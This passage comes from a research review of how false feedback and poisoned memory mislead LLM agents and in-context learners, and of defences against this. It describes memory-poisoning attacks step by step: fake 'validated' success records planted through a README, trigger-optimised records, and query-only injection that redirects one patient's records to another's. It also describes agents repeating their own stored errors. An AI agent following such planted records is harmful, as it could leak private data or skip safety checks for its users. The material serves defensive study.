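Criticism with real web sources did the most damage, with GPT-4o and o3-mini both losing more than 50%. This result is harder to compare with the others because Ming and colleagues used a different set of questions, keeping only those for which a web search had found plausible support for another answer three times in a row. Some of these questions may be open to dispute, so changing the answer may not always be a mistake. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

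GPT-4o reacted strongly to a bare "this looks incorrect", even though the remark gives no more information than a reward of 0. The wording may explain this, but so may the setting. The remark came directly after the answer, and some versions asked the model to try again, so the model could partly have been complying with a request. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the score was one of several in a list of old attempts.

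### When the model already has an answer in mind

Research on labelled examples suggests that a model's own preference among answers can keep it from following false feedback, though less reliably in larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, scored 90.3% when the labels in its examples were correct and 22.5% when they were all reversed.

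Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Yet the tuned versions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". So the tuning seems to have made the models both better at learning from labels and more reliant on familiar meanings.

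*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that reversed labels affected larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as fit in their contexts. Reversed labels usually made the models significantly worse on tasks where they beat chance with correct labels. Together these results make it hard to argue that language models generally ignore labels, though all the models tested are now old.

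### What could explain the different results

Selection is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. Removing the wrong answers raised the same Llama model's accuracy on the same tasks by more than 20 points. Selection also explains how a reward can matter a great deal to a system whose model mostly copies. The size of the loss when the filter itself relies on false rewards is still conjecture.

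Prior preference is also a good explanation. When the labels were meaningless codes, the model had only the verdicts to learn from, and without them it did not learn at all. Kwon and colleagues could not tell whether their models failed to understand the rewards or understood them and followed their own preferences anyway. They list cases where rewards conflict with those preferences as untested. The label-code result does not settle the question either, because Monea and colleagues compared having verdicts with having none and did not report results with inverted verdicts for the codes.

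The form of the feedback probably matters, but the evidence is limited. Kwon and colleagues found that flipped verdicts did more harm than flipped numbers, but only for one model on one benchmark. Monea and colleagues also gave their verdicts in words, which may be one reason inverting them had a visible effect. Ming and colleagues show that invented reasons can make a false verdict more influential, but they did not compare words with numbers.

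DPT, whose regret rose fivefold under attack, was trained for ICRL, and the models that Kwon and colleagues tested were not. This is the most obvious difference between them, but its effect is hard to isolate because the tasks, attacks and networks also differ. The earlier finding that training on arbitrary symbols makes models follow reversed labels more readily suggests that training for ICRL would have an effect. But a model doesn't need that training to be affected, since Llama had none and still lost accuracy when verdicts were inverted.

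### An experiment that would separate learning from copying

A decisive test would use options that the model has no prior preference between, such as two buttons with random names, and would change only the rewards in the record. Suppose the record shows four presses of button A and twelve of button B, and three presses of each button had a reward of 1 while the rest had 0. A has the higher average reward, but B appears three times as often. Swapping every 1 and 0 makes B the better choice and changes nothing else in the record.

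The table gives the probability of choosing A for an ideal learner and for a pure copier. The ideal learner uses posterior sampling and starts with every win rate equally plausible. The copier chooses each button in proportion to how often it appears.

| Rewards in the record | Learner | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| True | 95% | 25% |
| Swapped | 5% | 25% |
| None | 50% | 25% |

A real model would probably fall between the two. The difference between its first two rows would measure how much the rewards matter, and the last row would measure its tendency to copy. Researchers would need to shuffle the order of the presses and the names of the buttons between runs, since models respond to position and may prefer some names.

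The experimenter could then repeat the test on the same models after training them for ICRL, and vary whether the feedback is a number, a one-word verdict or an argument. Replacing the buttons with answers to familiar factual questions would show how much false feedback it takes to overcome a preference. To measure selection separately, the experimenter could hide the rewards from the model and use them only to decide which presses it sees. Some of the models should have more than 100 billion parameters, since the bandit tests on Gemma 2 suggest the answer may change with model size.

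## Misleading experience that contains no instruction

Context poisoning includes more than prompt injection. Some attacks plant false experience instead of instructions, so a filter that removed every planted instruction would not stop them. Agents also fill their own contexts with mistakes when no attacker is involved.

### False records of success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) attacks DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The agent saves a record of each successful task, containing the request and the procedure that handled it. When a new request arrives, it retrieves similar records and puts them in its prompt as examples.

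The attacker prepared 110 such records. A hundred describe sound practice, such as counting duplicate rows before deleting them. The other ten describe dangerous shortcuts, such as marking a file's format check as passed without running it, or uploading data to an outside server. These ten records have the same form as the sound ones and are tagged "validated" and "safe".

The attacker cannot write to the memory directly, so he puts the records in a document that the agent will read, such as a project's README file. The agent runs code in the document that saves the records where later sessions will find them. This first step resembles an injection. In later sessions the document is gone, and the agent reads only records that look like its own past successes.

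DataInterpreter searches its memory in two ways. A word-based search scores each record by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. An embedding-based search converts the request and the records into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and picks the records whose lists are closest to the request's. This search can match a request about "missing entries" to a record about "null values" even though the phrases share no words. The agent receives up to three records from each search, so a planted record has to rank highly in only one.

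Srivastava and He tested the agent with 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning data or preparing a report. The agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. Planted records made up 9% of the memory, so a random draw of 48 would have included about four. However, the researchers wrote both the test requests and the records, and a real memory might hold many more genuine records on the same topics. They credit the combined search with much of the effect but did not report results for either search alone.

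These figures measure retrieval. Srivastava and He say that the agent then imitates the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. In *MemoryDojo*, where the poison enters through a tool result, agents usually ignored the plain version even after retrieving it, so retrieving a poisoned record does not always change what an agent does.

There are still good reasons to expect the agent to imitate the planted record. The record is labelled a success, which a learner would treat as a high reward for that procedure. A model that copies what it is shown, as in the replay tests, would imitate the procedure even without the label. The agent also cannot tell a planted record from one of its own, because the memory does not store each record's source.

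### Attackers with more access and with less

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier attack that needed much more access. The attacker had to be able to write directly to the memory, and the victim's request had to contain a trigger, a short phrase chosen in advance. An optimiser picked the trigger's words so that requests containing them had embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The planted records also contained the trigger, so requests with the trigger retrieved them, while other requests retrieved genuine records.

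In tests on driving, question-answering and healthcare agents, 81.2% of requests with a trigger retrieved only planted records. When this happened, the agent produced the harmful action 59.4% of the time. The researchers also report that 62.6% of attacks had the intended final effect, but this figure may include failures that the attack did not cause. One healthcare agent produced the harmful action after only 7.7% of these retrievals, yet 68.9% of the attacks on it counted as successful. That agent answered only about a third of ordinary requests correctly.

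An attacker with an ordinary user account needs neither the trigger nor the direct access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called MINJA. It mainly requires that all users of the agent share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it in its reasoning, and stores the question with that reasoning. The attacker then asks more questions about A, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records and follows the reasoning in them, until a question about A without the claim returns B's data. The memory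 now holds ordinary questions stored with false reasoning, and those questions closely match whatever the victim later asks about A.

On average, the false reasoning appeared in 98.2% of the attacker's requests and 76.8% of the victims' later requests. The victims' rate ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent that used GPT-4o. Genuine records sometimes weakened the attack. As the number of other users' requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for the shopping agent hardly changed.

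The shopping agent was supposed to store only attempts that satisfied its user. That rule offers little protection here, because the attacker is the user who judges the poisoned attempts.

### A false belief in a Pokémon game

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes false beliefs that arose without an attacker. In the remakes of the first Pokémon games, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original game has no such item, but the model playing it became fixated on the tea, presumably because its training data described the remakes.

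When such beliefs filled its context, the model could repeat the same false statement against common sense or adopt strange strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint. The report describes such fixations as not uncommon but gives no rate.

The tea example also suggests that deleting false entries, the usual remedy, may not be enough. If the mistake came from the model's training, clearing its notes would help only until the model made the same mistake again.

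### Accuracy after a history of errors

An agent that makes one mistake after another may be reacting to its earlier mistakes, or it may do worse as its context gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations with a simple task. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

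The relevant measure is whether the model adds correctly on each turn, even if the total it starts from is wrong. If the total should be 52 but the model has written 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as correct. Otherwise, a single mistake would make every later turn look like a new error.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. If accuracy falls by turn 100 even when the history is entirely correct, the fall must come from the length of the context. Any further fall as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, since the length stays the same.

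Accuracy fell both because the history grew longer and because it contained errors. Length affected larger models less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still made more mistakes as the researchers put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

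Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Shortening the history helped models without thinking, which is further evidence that the earlier errors caused the harm.

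Thinking does not protect against every kind of error in the context. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, reasoning models did much worse after reading a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve. The task may explain the difference, since a model can look up a number again without considering its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine the wrong solution.

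Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that the agent similarly repeated earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are weaker evidence than the addition task because nobody edited the histories. An agent may repeat a mistake because the mistake is already in its history, or because the same step is hard for it each time.

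### Mistakes that return through memory

An agent's errors can carry over to later tasks if the agent stores them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested this with three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks from its memory as examples and could add its own attempts to that memory.

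The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully under four rules for adding attempts.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

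On health records and driving, agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored none. The agents with checked memories did best while storing around a thousand records, so a large memory isn't necessarily harmful.

Another test on the driving agent showed that errors in the records were responsible. The researchers let the agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its recorded solutions with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, it fell further behind this corrected version over time. With checked records, the gap shrank and eventually disappeared.

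In what the paper calls error propagation, the agent follows a flawed example, stores its own flawed result, and later retrieves that result as another example. Agents follow a record more closely when its task resembles the current one, so a mistake has the most influence on the tasks where a correct record would have been most useful.

More recent open models show related problems, but not consistently. *More Memory, Worse Agents* compares agents that store their trajectories with agents that also store rules inferred from them. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, adding rules lowered the success rate to 7.2%, from 20.0% with trajectories alone and 9.4% without memory. With Gemma-4-31B, adding rules raised it to 56.3%, from 51.7% with trajectories alone and 44.2% without memory.

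The paper found an association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove that faulty rules cause more faulty rules through new trajectories. The models tested were also not the strongest of 2026. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they may avoid the specific effect that Sinha and colleagues measured, but the Qwen3 results alone can't establish that.

### True records that teach the wrong lesson

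A planted record of a shortcut could also be true. Suppose DataInterpreter once skipped the format check on a file that another program had already checked, and the analysis went well. An accurate record of that success could read exactly like the attacker's. If the record leaves out the earlier check, the agent may learn to skip the step on files that nobody has checked. Pan and colleagues describe this loss of scope.

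Even correct records can be unhelpful. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, the researchers deleted records that had repeatedly preceded poor results, although every record the agent had added had passed the strict check. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on the health-record task and from 63.3% to 67.7% on the network-attack task. The deleted records often came from tasks that looked similar to the current one but needed a different answer.

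*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) found that a defence that learns from real attacks can start blocking legitimate work.

Selection can mislead even a learner that draws sound conclusions from what it reads. Suppose an agent has pulled arm A of a bandit 10 times and won 8 times, and has pulled arm B 40 times and won 12 times. If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand, posterior sampling picks A more than 99% of the time. Now suppose a filter keeps only the wins. The context holds 8 wins for A and 12 for B, all genuine. A learner that doesn't know about the filter picks B with probability

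$$\frac{12+1}{(12+1)+(8+1)-0} = \frac{13}{22} \approx 59\%.$$

A pure copier picks B 60% of the time because 12 of the 20 entries are B. Both now prefer the worse arm, although every entry in the record is true.

### What a detector of instructions could catch

Content that gives commands without the authority to do so appears in some of these cases, but mostly before the poison reaches memory.

| Case | When the poison enters | When the agent reads it later |
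|---|---|---|
| Planted successes | Possible, if the detector also inspects code in documents | Unlikely, because the records look like the agent's own |
| Records behind a trigger | No opportunity, because the attacker writes to the memory directly | Unlikely, because the records are examples rather than orders |
| False reasoning built up through requests | Partly possible, while the false claim is still attached | Unlikely once the request is an ordinary question |
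| The agent's own errors | No outside text to inspect | Unlikely, because the agent wrote them |
| True records that mislead | Nothing false or unauthorised to find | Unlikely for the same reason |

Looking for imperative sentences would not help detect planted successes. Srivastava and He's planted and sound records both use the imperative, since both give advice on how to do a task. The goals in the Pokémon game were also orders of a kind, but the model had set them itself.

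Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a detector of attacks at the point of entry. When its prompt described the trick of moving one patient's data to another, it caught 261 of 270 attacks on the two medical databases. The same prompt caught none of the 225 attacks on the shopping and question-answering agents. A general prompt to flag any possible risk caught 82 of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on one of the medical databases. A detector can therefore work well against a false claim of a kind described in its prompt, but this is closer to recognising a known trick than to recognising instructions.

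### Whether intent matters

A frozen policy receives only the contents of its context, so an entry has the same effect whether an attacker, a faulty program or the agent itself wrote it. For example, Sinha and colleagues used the addition task to study how models react to their own mistakes, but the researchers inserted those mistakes into the history themselves, which was in effect a poisoning attack.

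Intent does affect which entries reach the context. An attacker can write a record to match common requests, label it as safe, and aim it at the decision he wants to change. In the bandit tests by Sasnauskas and colleagues, a trained attacker harmed DPT more than random changes to the rewards did. Accidents can still cause much of the damage, and they may be far more common. But a defender can expect a repaired logger to stay fixed, while a blocked attacker can look for another way in.

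## Can a policy be trained to recover from a poisoned context?

Statisticians often protect an average from bad data by discarding the most extreme values. A bandit algorithm can do the same with its recorded rewards, which works fairly well when false rewards are rare but mostly fails when 40% of the rewards may be false. Sasnauskas and colleagues did much better at that rate by training the network against attackers, although the protection is incomplete.

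### Discarding the extreme rewards

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest values and the same share of the highest, then averages the rest. Suppose arms A and B again have true averages of 0.8 and 0.5, and individual rewards vary around these with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker subtracts 2 from 40% of A's rewards, which lowers A's plain average to 0.

Trimming 40% of A's rewards from each end removes all the corrupted rewards from the bottom and the highest genuine rewards from the top. The remaining rewards are the lowest third of A's genuine ones, which average about 0.47. B's trimmed mean is still 0.5, so an agent that compares trimmed means prefers B. If the attacker also adds 2 to 40% of B's rewards, B's trimmed mean rises to about 0.83.

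The same method works well when the contamination rate is 10%, because it keeps the lower eight-ninths of A's genuine rewards. These average about 0.74, so A stays well ahead.

*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) introduces crUCB (contamination-robust UCB), a version of UCB that replaces each arm's average reward with a trimmed mean or a similar estimate. The motivating example is education, where an algorithm might choose between explanations of a maths problem using students' ratings, some of which are careless. The paper assumes that the attacker may know everything and write any value, but that no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of any arm's rewards is false at any time.

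They proved that regret grows about as slowly as it does for ordinary UCB without an attack, provided that

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{4\left(\Delta + 4\sigma\sqrt{6\log T}\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share trimmed from each end, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $T$ is the number of steps. For arms A and B over 500 steps, the right-hand side is about 1%, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks that did DPT the most harm. Niss and Tewari call the condition quite strong, and in their simulations crUCB also worked well at rates of 5% and 10%.

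The user has to choose $\alpha$ in advance, although guessing slightly wrong did little harm. The timing of the false rewards was a more serious problem. When Niss and Tewari put them all at the start of a run, every algorithm they tested did badly.

Sasnauskas and colleagues had to repair crUCB before using it as a comparison. When an arm has only one or two recorded rewards, trimming can remove all of them, and the algorithm then treats the arm's average reward as 0. With no attack and 10% trimming, the original version had a regret of 79.3. They changed the exploration bonus to count only the rewards left after trimming, which reduced regret to 9.2. The figures below are for the repaired version.

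### Training the agent and its attackers together

The adversarially trained DPT, or AT-DPT, starts as an ordinary DPT that has finished its pretraining. It then goes through 20 rounds of further training on 200 bandits, each with its own attacker. A round has three steps:

1. The agent plays 500 steps in every bandit while the attackers corrupt its rewards. The agent's record holds the corrupted rewards, and the attacker receives the true ones.
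2. Each attacker adjusts its shifts with REINFORCE, a method that tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that scored well. An attacker scores well when the agent earns little and the shifts stay within the budget.
3. The agent trains on its corrupted records. For each record $D^\dagger$, the target is the arm that is truly best, $a^*$, and training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid D^\dagger, s)$.

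The next round begins with the new attackers and the new agent. The agent isn't told which rewards are false, only which arm was best in the bandit that produced each record. With enough examples, it can learn what corrupted records tend to look like and how to estimate the arms' true average rewards from them.

Regret rose sharply in the first few rounds, as the attackers improved, and then fell as the agent caught up. This extra training took about 0.4 hours on a GPU, compared with 3.4 hours for pretraining. At deployment the weights are frozen again, so the only defence is how the network processes its context.

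### How much regret the training removes

The table shows regret over 500 steps on the five-armed bandit, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and a budget of 3. The attackers in the AT-DPT row came from a separate training run, so the agent had not encountered them. The last column shows the worst result against six attackers, each trained against a different learner.

| Learner | No attack | Random shifts | Its own attacker | Worst of six attackers |
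|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 | 29.8 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 | 106.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 | 102.9 |

Under attack, AT-DPT had less than half of DPT's regret and less than a third of crUCB's. Robust Thompson sampling, which explores more to allow for corruption, barely improved on ordinary Thompson sampling. It did even worse with its recommended settings, so the table shows a version that Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned for this test.

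AT-DPT's advantage over crUCB grows with the contamination rate, as expected from how trimming works. In a separate test against attackers trained on Thompson sampling, crUCB's regret was 19.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 34.4 at 0.2 and 79.9 at 0.4, while AT-DPT's was 14.2, 19.4 and 29.8. With no attack, crUCB did slightly better than AT-DPT at the lowest rate, so a simple trimmed mean is a reasonable choice if false rewards are rare.

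The next table covers the other tasks, again with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and with each network facing its own attacker.

| Task | DPT, no attack | AT-DPT, no attack | DPT, attacked | AT-DPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit (regret, lower is better) | 3.35 | 3.89 | 71.42 | 2.49 |
| Darkroom2 (reward, higher is better) | 306.8 | 267.4 | 143.5 | 242.2 |
| Miniworld (reward, higher is better) | 110.0 | 112.7 | 70.2 | 104.8 |

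The most striking result comes from the linear bandit, where a version of LinUCB designed to resist corruption still had a regret of 35.36 under its own attacker, while AT-DPT's regret was slightly lower with an attack than without one. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, AT-DPT's regret was 1.37 with an attack, clearly below 3.89. This is probably because an attacker who always lowers the rewards of good arms and raises those of bad ones reveals which are which, and AT-DPT has learned to use this. False rewards are also easier to spot in this task because all ten average rewards depend on two weights, so a shift that doesn't fit the same pattern stands out.

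In Darkroom2, the training lowered DPT's reward by 13% when there was no attack. Natural policy gradient came close to AT-DPT under attack, but only after 100 practice episodes in each room. The Miniworld results agree in direction with the others, but have wide error margins of about ±15 points.

Some of the gain may come from exposure to unusual rewards during training. In Darkroom2, for example, the unfamiliar reward of 3 stopped misleading the agent after one more round of training. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a version on random shifts alone, without an attacker. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, under the attacker trained against DPT, regret was 33.2 for DPT, 24.3 for this version and 17.1 for AT-DPT. Exposure to random corruption thus accounts for about half of the improvement, and the rest requires training against an attacker.

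### Attacks that the training does not stop

Against random shifts, AT-DPT did no better than plain DPT, with a regret of 38.7 compared with 37.2. These shifts hurt it more than its own attacker did. A version trained only on random shifts did no better against them, with a regret of 21.0 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, compared with 20.4 for AT-DPT. This is evidence against the explanation that AT-DPT had learned to expect shifts aimed at the good arms and misread the others. The results are discouraging for anyone more worried about faulty loggers than about attackers. The best learner against random shifts in the first table is crUCB, with a regret of 31.8.

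Small attacks also remain a problem. With an attack budget of 1 in training and testing, AT-DPT's regret under its own attacker was 29.3, compared with 31.6 for DPT and 30.1 for Thompson sampling. These differences are within the margin of error. With no attack, AT-DPT's regret was 14.7, higher than that of either alternative, so someone who expected only attacks of this size would have no reason to use it.

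Adaptive attackers, which follow the agent's history, succeed almost completely unless the agent has trained against them. The table again uses $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and a budget of 3, with attackers trained for 400 rounds.

| Agent | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
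| DPT | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Under the adaptive attacker, the AT-DPT trained only against fixed shifts was no better than crUCB. Training against adaptive attackers lowered regret to 37.1, but raised it to 21.3 when there was no attack and to 38.0 under the simpler attacker. Regret without an attack varied between runs (±9), so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

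Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training one agent against a mixture of attackers and contamination rates. This might well help, but an attacker who knows the mixture can look for an attack or contamination rate outside it. The jump from 22.8 to 88.1 indicates how much such an attacker could gain.

### When the record no longer reveals the best arm

No training can help when the corrupted record is the same whichever arm is best. Suppose arms A and B give rewards of 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss), with win rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and an attacker can replace each reward with probability 0.4. The attacker turns every reward he controls on A into a loss, so A's recorded win rate is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. On B, he turns 45% of the rewards he controls into wins and the rest into losses, so B's recorded win rate is also $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.48$.

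The agent now records wins at the same rate on both arms. It would record the same rates if B were the better arm and the attacker had swapped his treatment of the two, so the best arm is no longer identifiable, even with unlimited data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attacker cannot make the rates equal, because he can lower A's recorded win rate only to 0.72 and raise B's only to 0.55.

Niss and Tewari give a similar example, in which the attacker changes only the worse arm's rewards but can choose which ones. He can then hide any gap up to $\varepsilon$. They point out that if the gap between the two best arms is smaller than $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

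The attackers that AT-DPT trained against are easier to detect, because rewards on its bandits can take any value and each arm's false rewards are all shifted by the same amount. If the attacker subtracts 2 from 40% of A's rewards, the recorded rewards form two separate groups, one around 0.8 and one around −1.2. An agent that knows each arm's true average lies between 0 and 1 can dismiss the lower group and estimate A's average from the other. A trimmed mean doesn't use this limit, so it also discards good rewards from the top.

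A small shift leaves no such clue. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.375 from 40% of A's rewards and adds 0.375 to 40% of B's, which fits easily within a budget of 1. Both recorded averages become 0.65. The false and genuine rewards overlap so much that each arm looks like an unpoisoned one with slightly more noise (a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.3). Only a slight skew in the rewards shows which arm the attacker lowered. By a rough calculation, an agent would need several thousand pulls of each arm to detect that skew reliably, and a run has 500 steps.

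Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly say that, if AT-DPT's training succeeds, the network should behave like posterior sampling with a posterior that accounts for how attackers corrupt the data. Their usual analysis then applies as long as the arms' true average rewards remain identifiable, and regret should rise as the corruption makes the arms harder to tell apart.

An agent trained against attackers with a budget of 1 was also tested against attackers with larger budgets. Its regret was 29.3 at a budget of 1 and 28.5 at a budget of 3, while DPT's rose from 31.6 to 58.2. The larger shifts that these budgets allowed apparently gave the attackers no extra advantage over the trained agent.

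An attacker with a budget of 3 can make any attack that an attacker with a budget of 1 can. Yet the attackers with the larger budget raised AT-DPT's regret only to 24.2 in the main test. They had probably not learned that small shifts work better, in which case 24.2 understates what a skilled attacker could do with the same budget. Testing the main agent against small attacks would show whether it does.

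The knowledge that helps a policy detect large shifts can also mislead it on unfamiliar tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, most offline ICRL methods struggle with unfamiliar data because they rely on approximate Bayesian inference from the training tasks. AT-DPT may be especially vulnerable to this problem. If an arm had a true mean reward of 2, a network that had learned to treat such rewards as fake would presumably ignore the best arm.

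### What the training requires

AT-DPT needs every training example to be labeled with the best action. On a simulated bandit, the experimenter sets each arm's average reward and so knows which arm is best, but real tasks rarely come with such labels. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with the second-best arm, regret under AT-DPT's own attacker rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret without an attack rose from 13.0 to 25.9. In Darkroom2, making 30% of the labels poor lowered the reward under attack from 242.2 to 178.6. That is still more than DPT earned under its own attacker, but the protection depends on good labels.

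The training also assumes that the attacker changes only rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues leave false observations and actions to later work. There is also no proof that the training converges, ideally to an equilibrium in which neither the agent nor any attacker could do better by changing strategy alone. The researchers think convergence would be hard to prove, so the evidence for AT-DPT consists of the tests.

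### Training for hostile surroundings and poor data

Another approach trains the network on data from environments that are actually hostile. In *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Dong, Hsu and colleagues create several variants of each training task. In each variant, a disturbance acts alongside the agent and changes the states its actions lead to and the rewards they earn. They then train the network on records from these variants, using the same method as DPT.

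The disturbances stay fixed while the experimenter works out the best policy for each variant. This avoids the computationally demanding search for a policy that does best against the worst possible opponent. But the network never faces an attacker that responds to its weaknesses, as it would in AT-DPT's training. In Dark Room, the method earned more reward than the alternatives tested, especially under kinds of disturbance missing from its training.

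A disturbance that pushes the agent off course poses a different problem from a poisoned context, because the agent's record of what happened is still true and the agent should learn from it. The agent should discount a record that an attacker has falsified. A network that learned to trust its record in a hostile room could be as easy to deceive as DPT, but the paper does not test this.

Its second method may be more useful here because it doesn't need an expert to supply labels. A partly trained network plays in each variant and improves as its context fills. Its early episodes then serve as example records, and actions from its later, better episodes serve as labels for the next round of training. For reward poisoning, the experimenter runs the attack during training and so could pick the better episodes by their true rewards, but the labels would still be only as good as the network's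 best play.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Decision Importance Transformer, which also learns without perfect labels, using old trajectories in which the agent often acted badly. One network estimates how much better each recorded action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, and a second network imitates the actions, giving more weight to the better ones. This helps when the recorded actions are poor, but it offers no obvious protection against false rewards. The estimates come from the recorded trajectories, so a falsely high reward could give a bad action more weight.

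Outside reinforcement learning, *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* shows theoretically that a very simple transformer, pretrained adversarially, can classify robustly on tasks it has not seen. The examples in its context are clean, though, so the result doesn't cover a poisoned context.

### Training a language model to repair its reasoning

AT-DPT trains a network to treat its rewards as possibly wrong. A language model that copies what it reads would need to learn to treat the trajectory itself as possibly wrong. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do roughly that with a method called GASP, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

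Training starts from competition mathematics problems that the model solves in all four of four attempts. The researchers cut off one of its correct solutions at the beginning or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length. The model first acts as a polluter, rewriting roughly the next tenth of the solution to include a misleading step that still reads naturally. It then acts as an agent, continuing from the corrupted text and giving an answer. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct, and otherwise the polluter does. No person or other model has to mark the individual steps.

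At first the agent hardly ever recovers, which makes it difficult to train. The training method, GRPO, has the agent make several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from them. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts, that probability is about 8%.

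Li and colleagues therefore add what they call repair guidance. They show the model both the correct passage and the corrupted one, ask it to write a short repair, and then train it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone. The model assigns a higher probability to its own repairs than to ones written by GPT-5, so it needs less training to produce them.

The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems that each model answered correctly after GPT-5 had corrupted part of its reasoning. The corruptions used in GASP's training were made without GPT-5.

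| Model | Before training | Self-play without repairs | With GPT-5's repairs | GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 52.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 56.0 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 61.4 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 |

The training improved all four models' accuracy on problems without corruption, for example from 84.9% to 93.7% for Qwen3-8B. AT-DPT, by contrast, usually performed slightly worse when there was no attack. The models also became much better at finding and explaining the first mistake in someone else's solution. On one such test, their scores rose from 12–18% to 87–95%.

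These gains are very large, but the scores in the table cover only problems that the model had answered correctly four times out of four without corruption. This restriction sensibly separates recovery from mathematical ability. It also means that 98% is not the model's accuracy on mathematics in general.

The starting scores are also surprisingly low. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points after reading a wrong solution, while these models lost about 85. Here the false step is inside the model's own unfinished reasoning, which may make it much harder to reject. But Qwen3-4B also scored only 19.8% on commonsense questions with mildly altered wording, about what it would get by guessing among the five options, although it had always answered the original versions correctly. It may be failing for a simpler reason, such as the format of its answers,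 and the training might have fixed that too. An independent replication would help establish how much of the gain is real recovery.

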